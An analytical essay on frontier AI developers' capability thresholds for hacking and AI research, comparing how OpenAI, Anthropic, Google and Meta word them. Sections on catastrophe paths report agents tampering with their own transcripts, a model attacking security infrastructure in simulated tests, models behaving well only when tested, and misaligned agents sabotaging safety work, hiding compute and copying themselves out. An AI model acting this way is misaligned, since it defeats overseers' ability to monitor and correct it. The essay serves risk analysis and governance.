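# Capability thresholds for AI in hacking and AI research as signals of heightened risk

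## What a capability threshold is

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in its post *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the top threshold for hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI had written that threshold in April 2025, when it had no model at that level, and had promised to halt development of any model that reached it until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. If the developer ties a specific action to the threshold, such as tighter security or a pause, the threshold is also a trigger for that action. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, publish these thresholds in their safety policies, most often for hacking, AI research and help with biological weapons. Writing them early lets a company think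 about danger fairly calmly, before it has a dangerous model and must also consider customers, rivals and a launch date.

### The if-then commitment

Each threshold is part of a conditional promise. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the general form: once a model can do X, the developer must have protections Y ready, and it will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them. To work, the promise needs a stated ability, a test for it, a decision that a model has it, and a required response.

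The primer's worked example concerns weapons, but thresholds for hacking work the same way. The stated ability, or "tripwire", is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. To test for this directly, researchers would recruit determined people with some money and no expertise, tell them to build such a weapon, give half of them the model, and count the successes in each group. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use stand-ins, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or (most often, as of 2024) sets of questions.

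Answering a set of test questions is much easier than doing the real task they stand for, so a model that can't answer biology questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. A high score is much less informative, because the model may have memorised similar questions from its training data, or may know the facts and still be a poor guide in a laboratory. Question sets can therefore be enough to judge that a weak model is below a threshold, but not whether a strong model has crossed it, and that judgement gets harder as models improve. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, judged in February 2026 that its newest model fell short of its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. One remedy in the Carnegie primer is a buffer, which means the developer acts when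 tests suggest the ability is near, without waiting for proof.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that contains the threshold Astra reached, an internal committee weighs test results together with any other evidence, and company leaders make the final decision.

In response, the developer in the weapons example must make sure that a determined user can't get the dangerous advice out of the released model. It must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep it, which in practice means pausing when the warning signs appear.

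METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had described much the same structure a year earlier in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The post also calls for accountability, meaning that outsiders should be able to verify that the developer is keeping its promise, and the developer shouldn't change the policy in a rushed or opaque way. Both METR and the Carnegie primer present the if-then form as a compromise. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can agree to the same policy as someone who thinks they will never arrive, because the sceptic expects it to require little beyond testing. Most of the argument depends on a condition METR attached, that the tests be accurate enough. METR said that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient, and saw them partly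 as practice for regulation.

### Terms used for abilities and tests

An **exploit** is a working method of using a flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. A **zero-day** is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. A zero-day exploit uses such a flaw. Someone who finds a flaw may still be unable to exploit it. In *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the policy, OpenAI left finding flaws out of its definition of low hacking risk, reasoning that the harm comes more from building an exploit and using it against a target.

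**AI R&D** is the research and engineering that produces more capable AI models. OpenAI calls a model's ability to speed up this work "AI self-improvement". **AI R&D acceleration** is how many times faster AI capability improves than in a stated earlier period. It can differ a lot from the increase in researchers' productivity, since researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments to finish. Anthropic amended its policy in April 2026 to clarify that its threshold refers to the pace of capability improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met this threshold.

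**Elicitation** is the effort to draw out a model's best performance in a test. Developers write it into their policies because a careless test can understate a model's ability and give false reassurance. OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps). Even then, it treats the score as a lower bound on what people may eventually get out of the model. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking several answers and keeping the best, but it thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

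**Safeguards** are measures against misuse, theft of the model or unauthorised action by the model. Refusals, user monitoring and restricted access all help protect against malicious customers. They do much less against a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. For that risk, developers train the model to stay within its instructions, monitor what it does, and deny it access it doesn't need. The mix of safeguards changes over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies most heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave.

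**Human parity** is performance equal to that of a named group of people on the same tasks. The term means little without details of who the people are and what time, tools and budget they have. A model could match a professional who has an hour but fall far short of the same professional with a month and a team, and both could accurately be called comparisons with "expert level" performance.

### Why developers measure ability

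A developer could set its threshold elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body for frontier developers, compares the options.

The simplest kind is a compute threshold, a limit on the computation used to train a model. Developers can measure it fairly easily, and so far models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit misses small models with dangerous skills and catches large harmless ones. The Forum recommends compute thresholds at best as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

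Risk thresholds go straight to the thing people care about. They cap the expected harm from releasing a model, in roughly this sense:

expected harm = probability of the event × size of the harm

Aviation regulators work this way. They set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they have long flight records and understand well how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and the failures that worry them most may be kinds that have never happened. Someone would also have to decide how much expected harm is acceptable. That is not a technical question, and the Forum thinks the discussion should extend well beyond the developers.

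To set an outcome-based threshold, a developer names a catastrophe and describes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause it. The developer then asks whether the model being assessed would make any of those scenarios possible. Meta uses this approach and, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. On a strict reading of "uniquely", a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already get elsewhere would never cross the threshold, however skilled it was.

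The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons why thresholds came to be based on capability rather than on compute or risk. A model's ability to write zero-day exploits bears on hacking risk much more directly than the amount of computation used to train it, and developers can test for that ability today, which they can't do for the probability of a catastrophe. This explanation seems right, though it rests on practicality. The Forum concedes that ability is only an indirect proxy for risk. Two models with identical hacking skill carry different risks if one company sells access to anybody and another admits only vetted defenders, yet both fall on the same side of any threshold for that skill.

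The categories also overlap in practice. METR counts capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it examined, including Meta's. Regulation has also moved toward capability thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define their risk tiers by model capabilities and may add risk estimates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

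A newer proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), would define capability more generally. It suggests thresholds that all developers would share, based on perplexity (a measure of how well a language model predicts text) alongside other tests. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. A single general score might be easier to compare between companies than the results of expert hacking trials. But it would share some of the weakness of compute thresholds, because it doesn't describe any particular dangerous act.

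### How the policies spread

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was its commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever the company's ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

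OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the beta Preparedness Framework. It covered hacking, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and "model autonomy", which then included AI research. OpenAI graded each risk low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored high or lower. The company described its levels as speculative and expected to refine them.

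Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, calling its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the framework was looser than its predecessors in one respect, because it listed possible protections but let the company decide case by case which ones each level required. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so. According to METR's table of the risks each policy covers, eleven of the twelve include hacking or malware in some form, and six include AI research.

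The companies have repeatedly revised these documents, sometimes changing what a level means. In OpenAI's 2023 version, the level that governed release measured the risk remaining after safeguards, so effective safeguards could lower a model from high to medium. Since April 2025, OpenAI's High and Critical levels have described the model's ability regardless of safeguards, and the company judges separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. Astra can therefore be rated Critical and still be on sale. Under the 2023 rules, that would have required safeguards good enough to lower its rating by two levels.

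Anthropic replaced its entire policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by the end of May. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but a model reached that level first. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. The April 2025 text still applied in late October, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026), which covers another, cheaper model at the same level as Astra.

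### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

A threshold for every worrying ability would be unmanageable, so developers have to select. OpenAI has published its rule. It tracks a capability, with regular tests and prepared safeguards, if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
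- **Severe:** the harm would be "severe" in the framework's defined sense.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with those attackers or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version had the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals". A cyberattack that cost its victims a billion dollars would fall short of the economic bar by a factor of hundreds. OpenAI says that it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms.

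An attack counts as "net new" if a weaker or poorer group could now carry out what previously took a capable state, even if attacks of that kind have happened before. Hacking easily qualifies on that reading.

The requirement that a risk be measurable differs from the others because it concerns the state of testing rather than the size of the danger. A threat that nobody can yet test for stays off the main list, however bad it might be. Partly for this reason, OpenAI keeps a second list, of "research categories". It includes nuclear weapons, a risk OpenAI says it can't fully study outside a classified setting. It also includes a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, because OpenAI considers its account of that threat too immature. Persuasion, one of the four original categories, is on neither list because OpenAI decided that it did not fit the criteria.

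That left three tracked categories in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which OpenAI separated from the old autonomy category. AI self-improvement fits the criteria least well, because faster research doesn't directly injure anyone. OpenAI argues that it belongs because AI capabilities could accelerate rapidly in a way that is hard to track, with severe consequences that are hard to predict and perhaps impossible to undo.

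## How skill at hacking or AI research could lead to catastrophe

A model that hacks well could cause severe harm fairly directly, by breaking into an important system. A model that is good at AI research could cause harm less directly, by speeding up AI progress and weakening human control over AI. Both paths involve several steps, and each step depends on an assumption that may be false.

### People using a model to attack

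Skilled hackers are scarce, and each can attack only so many targets at a time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that a fully autonomous system could work without breaks against many targets at once. This could lead to catastrophe only if the model's ability carries over from tests to real, defended systems. Attackers must also be able to use the model or one like it, whether by getting past its refusals, stealing its weights or downloading a similar model that is open to anyone.

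*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers, because attempts are cheap enough for attackers to afford many failures. Suppose a break-in is worth $100,000 to a criminal. If each attempt costs $10,000 in skilled labour, the criminal needs one in ten to succeed to break even. If each attempt costs $10, the criminal needs only one in 10,000.

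This path also leads to catastrophe only if defenders fix flaws too slowly and the damage adds up to something severe. At the High level, OpenAI worries mainly about many more attacks of existing kinds. At the Critical level, it worries that a single actor with exploits for all software could hack military or industrial systems. The Forum leaves open how to weigh many small attacks by novices against one very large attack. It also notes that company policies contain little about highly skilled state groups, which could do the most harm.

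There is evidence for the early steps. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to run full attacks on roughly 30 targets, according to Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026). But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI had so far mostly sped up or scaled existing attack methods, and that its effect on how often attacks occur was unknown. Reaching OpenAI's bar for severe harm would take a much larger step.

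### A model acting without authority

A model might also hack without being asked to. For this to happen, training must have failed to make the model respect its limits, the model must have access to useful tools, and the people responsible must fail to notice or stop it in time. The model doesn't need a larger hostile plan. It might break into a system simply because that is an easier way to get a good score on its task.

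Hacking skill matters because developers rely largely on software to contain risky models. They run the models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and use other software to monitor them. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that a model able to bypass these safeguards "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks." This remark applies to models that reach the framework's High level for hacking and can also carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

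The reference to "all other risks" makes sense because developers rely on tests and records to study each danger. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is informative only if the model stays inside the test and the records are accurate. If a model can alter those records, the developer can't fully trust its evidence about any other danger either. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that OpenAI agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts during the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

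More skilled models don't necessarily behave worse. OpenAI built a simulated test in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did.

That is encouraging, but a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that standard evaluations recently failed to tell ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, or to pursue goals their developer didn't want. A clean result therefore makes this path less likely but doesn't rule it out.

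### From automated research to loss of control

The path from skill at AI research to catastrophe starts with a large increase in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes models that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's. Current models don't yet match experts. GPT-6, for example, still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people at OpenAI can complete.

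Such a workforce could build a better model, which would enlarge or improve the workforce, so that the next model arrived sooner. Pulling the other way, good ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and the effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality, the paper's equations reduce to:

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is software quality and c is a constant. The exponent compares λ, the progress gained from extra research labour, with β, the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. With average estimates from historical data (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about a year and a half progress is ten times faster than today.

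A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But the inputs to this calculation are uncertain. They come from three subfields of AI research, and in two of these the 90% interval includes values at which progress would slow down. They also come from a period when computing power grew rapidly, which may have inflated them. The calculation also leaves out any limit that computing power would place on progress.

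The risk may rise well before AI does all the research. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, criticised the company's argument for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

The next step assumes that people can't check the work as fast as agents produce it. OpenAI worries that Critical self-improvement could create new capabilities and risks faster than its current oversight can identify them. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors already flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which staff review only about 50. They expect review to get harder as agents take over decisions about what to research, because people may then lose sight of the goals as well as the methods.

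A misaligned agent in this position could corrupt the data that trains its successor, or sabotage the tests meant to detect misalignment. The more capable successor might then do the same. The agent would have to escape detection and gain real influence over training, but this wouldn't require the explosive growth in the equation above. Anthropic, which is building these research systems, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of humans losing control.

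Even if the models stay obedient, the people who run them could gain a great deal of power. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government depend on no single actor being able to vastly outthink and outperform the others. Faster progress makes a small lead more significant. If progress were ten times faster than today, a rival three months behind would lack advances that now take two and a half years to make. A government might use such a lead to gain a decisive military advantage, and its rivals might attack or threaten to attack before it could.

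This last step assumes that rivals can't copy the advances quickly, and that better software turns into real-world power. Laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation could all slow it. Anthropic does expect some compounding. According to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company told investors in its November 2026 filing that using Claude internally would continuously speed up development and strengthen its lead.

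### Why the danger can begin before release

A model skilled at AI research could contribute to a catastrophe without being released to customers. Developers use their strongest models in-house first, so a model can spend months writing code, running experiments and helping to train its successor before anyone outside the company sees it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's autumn 2026 study linked faster progress at Anthropic to unreleased models. Unauthorised hacking can also start inside a company, and a thief can steal a model's weights before launch.

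Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) focused their proposals in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* on this internal use, following a workshop with 20 participants. They describe two thresholds, which they intend for communicating about risk and not as triggers.

A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up the agents would hurt the company's software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. At this point the threat models are sabotage of safety work and unauthorised internal deployment. An agent might falsify a safety experiment, plant bad training data or fail to report harmful behaviour in another model. It might also use computing power meant for ordinary experiments to run its own research.

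Threshold Two concerns agents improving until they have catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues think this may never happen.

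If it does, they expect laws and safety measures to lag behind. When the paper appeared in April 2025, government institutes in the United States and Britain tested models only before external release and had no way to follow models in internal use. They could therefore learn about a dangerous capability only after a company had worked with it for some time. The other threat is proliferation, through theft or through models copying themselves to outside computers.

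### How the two skills combine

An agent that does AI research can sabotage work that staff have given it access to. If it can also hack, it could take over servers it was never meant to reach and hide what it runs there. It could then use those servers to train models or search for zero-days without the developer knowing. Clymer and colleagues compare this kind of hidden takeover to Stuxnet, malware that concealed its code from Iranian scientists.

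Research skill can in turn improve hacking. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if agents choose research projects, one could use the company's computing power to become a better hacker and so get around safeguards more easily.

Combining the two skills also increases the danger of theft or escape, because hacking skill makes these events more likely and research skill makes them more harmful. Someone who steals a model capable of AI research can use it to build better models without hiring a skilled team. A model that copied itself out of a company could likewise keep improving, and become dangerous only months or years later. I think this is a weakness of judging the skills separately, since a model could fall somewhat short of both thresholds and still be dangerous because it has some of each skill.

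### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use hacking skill to find flaws and fix them before attackers exploit them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a testing system built around Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The same article reports a forecast from FIRST, an association of security response teams, which found that reported flaws were rising fast but the number needing urgent fixes was flat.

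*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents. The defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attackers got in through 28.3%. Once defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper treats this as an equilibrium. That seems too strong to me, because 23 contests could easily miss a moderate advantage for either side.

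A fix protects only the people who install it. Attackers took an average of about 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and about seven in 2025, while organisations' median time to finish patching recently rose from 32 to 43 days, according to industry figures in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. Disclosing a flaw can also help attackers. In 2026 an AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure.

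Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google research that gives both sides of the argument some support. Monthly disclosures of flaws doubled between January and August 2026, but only 0.23% of the year's flaws were known to have been exploited. However, attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Google's researchers suggest that AI may be helping attackers turn published flaws into exploits, but they haven't established how much of the increase it explains.

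Speeding up attackers and defenders equally might not preserve the balance between them. In the mathematical model from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the growth of attacker activity must stay below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they patch them. In one numerical example, AI speeds up patching, but discovery becomes the bottleneck and the number of exploits grows without limit.

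*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI can be a net benefit if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers. That is plausible for an organisation like Mozilla, but much less so for a poorly funded one running old systems. Critical sectors also need reliable defensive tools, while attackers can tolerate tools that often fail. I suspect that well-resourced defenders will benefit on balance and many others won't, which would leave many opportunities for severe harm. Better patching also gives only partial protection against a misaligned agent inside an AI company, because staff may have already granted it some of the access it needs.

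### Whether safety research keeps up

Automated research could also produce better safeguards. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems have already beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem. They list faster safety research among the reasons the worst outcomes they describe might not happen. Anthropic uses Claude to automate some evaluations and safety audits. If safety research sped up as much as capability research, faster progress wouldn't by itself put safety further behind.

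The agents doing the safety research may themselves need checking. An agent that falsifies an experiment could make a bad safeguard look good, and running more experiments wouldn't help. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues say developers shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them.

The other problem is lack of time. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, partly because defending against the most capable attackers requires security far beyond what leading companies have. If AI progress doubled in speed but preparation didn't get faster, models would advance as much in those two years as they would in four at today's pace. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each new model would also arrive sooner, leaving less time to check it before it helped build the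 next one.

A developer could deal with much of this by putting its extra research capacity into safety and waiting for the results. But a developer that waits risks losing ground to competitors, and cutting human checks is an obvious way to save time. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

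## How the thresholds are worded

Developers describe similar dangers in quite different words, and the wording affects which models count as dangerous. A complete definition would have five parts: who or what acts, what they do and to which target, how much human help they have, at what scale they work, and which baseline the developer compares them with.

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons comes close to this. A model reaches it by giving "novices" (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This definition leaves out only the scale, while most definitions for hacking and AI research leave out more.

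The comparison below covers four companies' definitions. OpenAI's come from its April 2025 framework, Anthropic's from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Google's from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), and Meta's from the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

### Hacking

| Definition | Who or what acts | Target or task | Human help | Scale | Baseline |
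|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model, for any user | Whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws | Little, since the model automates the work | Enough to remove existing bottlenecks | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (exploits) | The model with tools | Working zero-day exploits in hardened, critical, real-world systems | None | "Many" systems, all severity levels | Not stated |
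| OpenAI, Critical (attacks) | The model | Novel attack strategies against hardened targets, from plan to execution | A high-level goal only | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Anyone using the model | High-impact cyberattacks | Any amount | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, break-ins | An AI system that contributes substantially | An environment with security typical of its kind | Any amount | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Cost and time without frontier AI |
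| Meta, zero-days | An automated system | Flaws in popular software that take human expert teams a month or more to find | Little, since the system automates the work | As above | As above |
| Meta, scams | Fraudsters using automation | Long-running fraud and extortion | Any amount | As above | As above |

OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels in the same general way in every category. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

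A model reaches High for hacking if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up operations. OpenAI introduces the two ways listed in the table with the word "including", so a model might qualify in some other way, such as by giving good advice to thousands of unskilled criminals. OpenAI also doesn't say how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target has to be. A tester thinking of a company with up-to-date software and no security staff could rate a model High when a tester thinking of a bank would not.

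The Critical definition has more conditions. The first way to meet it requires a model to produce working exploits, not just find flaws, in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. The phrase "of all severity levels" is odd, because an attacker has little use for minor flaws. Read literally, it would exclude a model that found only the most serious ones. OpenAI probably means that the flaws a model can exploit must include the most serious ones.

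A model qualifies by the second route, which doesn't require zero-days, if it can take a goal someone gives it and devise and carry out a novel strategy against a hardened target. OpenAI singles out novel operations because they are unpredictable and scarce, and so generally pose the most serious threat. It doesn't explain how different an attack must be from earlier ones to count as novel.

The catastrophe OpenAI has in mind involves exploits for "all software", but a model can reach the Critical threshold with exploits for "many" systems. A model could therefore reach the threshold before it is able to cause the catastrophe, which seems sensible if the aim is to act early.

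According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can independently discover unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. A model that found flaws but couldn't exploit them would meet this summary of the threshold but not OpenAI's own definition.

Google has a single critical level for hacking, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. Google sets its levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. The published definition includes the added harm but not those capabilities.

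In practice this makes it partly a risk threshold. Expected harm depends on the model's skill, but also on how many people would attempt an attack and how well their targets would resist. If hospitals and power companies improved their defences, a model with the same skill could add less expected harm and fall below the level. OpenAI's definitions shift with defences only to the extent that the standard for "hardened" rises.

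In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe risks. These exist for weapons and misaligned models but not for hacking, so a model that helps with serious attacks short of the severe scale reaches no formal level. Google does set "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

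A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The hacking definition shows why this could matter. An outsider with all the test scores still couldn't tell whether the model had added expected harm "at severe scale" without knowing Google's assumptions about attackers and defenders.

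Under Meta's outcome-based approach, a model is High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any catastrophic scenario. This standard is easier to meet than "uniquely enable", the one METR described in its 2025 comparison of company policies. Meta now reserves the stricter phrase for its Critical level. A model is Critical if its deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. It is also Critical if developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario, even without deployment.

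Meta describes its levels as assessments of risk before mitigation, but one condition in its Critical definition depends on whether mitigation would work. Two models with identical skills could therefore get different ratings because Meta planned to release them in different ways.

Meta's financial bar is also vague. Meta calls its outcomes catastrophic, but one of its hacking outcomes requires only "significant financial loss", and its examples of what an attacker might achieve include holding a company to ransom. Read literally, Meta's definition covers far smaller attacks than OpenAI's bar of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, though Meta may not apply it that way.

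### Anthropic has no hacking threshold

Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for hacking, which is unusual because nearly all the company policies that METR compared in 2025 covered hacking or malware.

Anthropic doesn't explain it in the policy. It says more generally that it wants to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and handles other concerns elsewhere, such as through its usage policy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary for security professionals on the report of that name, counts four threat models in the report, the same as the number of thresholds.

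Hacking skill can still affect Anthropic's assessments indirectly. The misalignment threshold covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate capacity for independent action and deception. A model meets the threshold if these traits together make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model that can break into systems could gain access that nobody gave it, so better hacking would make this threshold easier to reach.

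In the research threshold, Anthropic also mentions weapons development as a field where rapid automation could threaten international security. It doesn't say whether that includes cyberweapons, and for now it evaluates only AI research under this threshold. Hacking otherwise comes up mainly in Anthropic's plans to protect its model weights from well-resourced attackers.

None of this covers the most direct route to harm, in which a customer uses a well-behaved model to attack someone else. Anthropic can still test models for that ability and restrict who gets access. But it hasn't said in advance how skilled a model must be to require stronger protection, and the main purpose of a capability threshold is to specify that.

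### AI research

| Definition | Who or what acts | Target or task | Human help | Scale | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model, as an assistant | Research engineering | Researchers direct the work | Every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (ability) | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | AI research | None, if research is fully automated | Not stated | Human scientists, with no further detail |
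| OpenAI, Critical (speed) | The model | A new generation of models | Not stated | One fifth of the time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic, substitution | Its models together | All the work of its research scientists and engineers | None | The whole research staff, with costs within a factor of five | That staff |
| Anthropic, speed | AI-assisted research as a whole | Improving overall AI capabilities | Any amount | Twice the rate of progress | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate, both without significant AI help |
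| Google, acceleration | A model already in use | AI development | Any amount | "Substantially" faster progress | Historical rates |
| Google, automation | The model | The work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | None | Any such team, at about the same total cost | That team |
| Meta, loss of control | AI development as a whole | New capabilities and behaviours | Any amount | Faster than Meta can evaluate them | Meta's evaluation process |

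Some definitions in this table describe what a model can do, such as replacing a research team, while others describe how the pace of progress changes once people use it. A developer can in principle test a model's abilities before putting it to work, but can observe a change in pace only afterwards.

OpenAI's High level falls between the two. A model reaches it if its impact is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The model can work differently from an engineer as long as it is equally useful. To judge this, OpenAI would have to estimate how much a real assistant would have helped its researchers in 2024, which a test of coding skill alone can't measure. The help would have been much greater for a researcher who had plenty of ideas and computing power but little time to write code than for one who was waiting for experiments to finish.

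OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as recursive self-improvement, which it equates with fully automated AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator, which should appear before progress speeds up, is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its reasoning model o1 to o3, but made in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

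The lagging indicator, a fivefold speedup, doesn't quite match the heading, which refers to full automation. OpenAI could meet the indicator while people still did an essential tenth of the work.

Google has two critical levels for AI research, acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates as a result. Google gives no number for "substantially". Because the wording describes something that has already happened, a forecast isn't enough to place a model at this level, although Google's alert thresholds might give some warning. The automation level depends on what a model is able to do, so a model could reach it before Google had used the model for any research.

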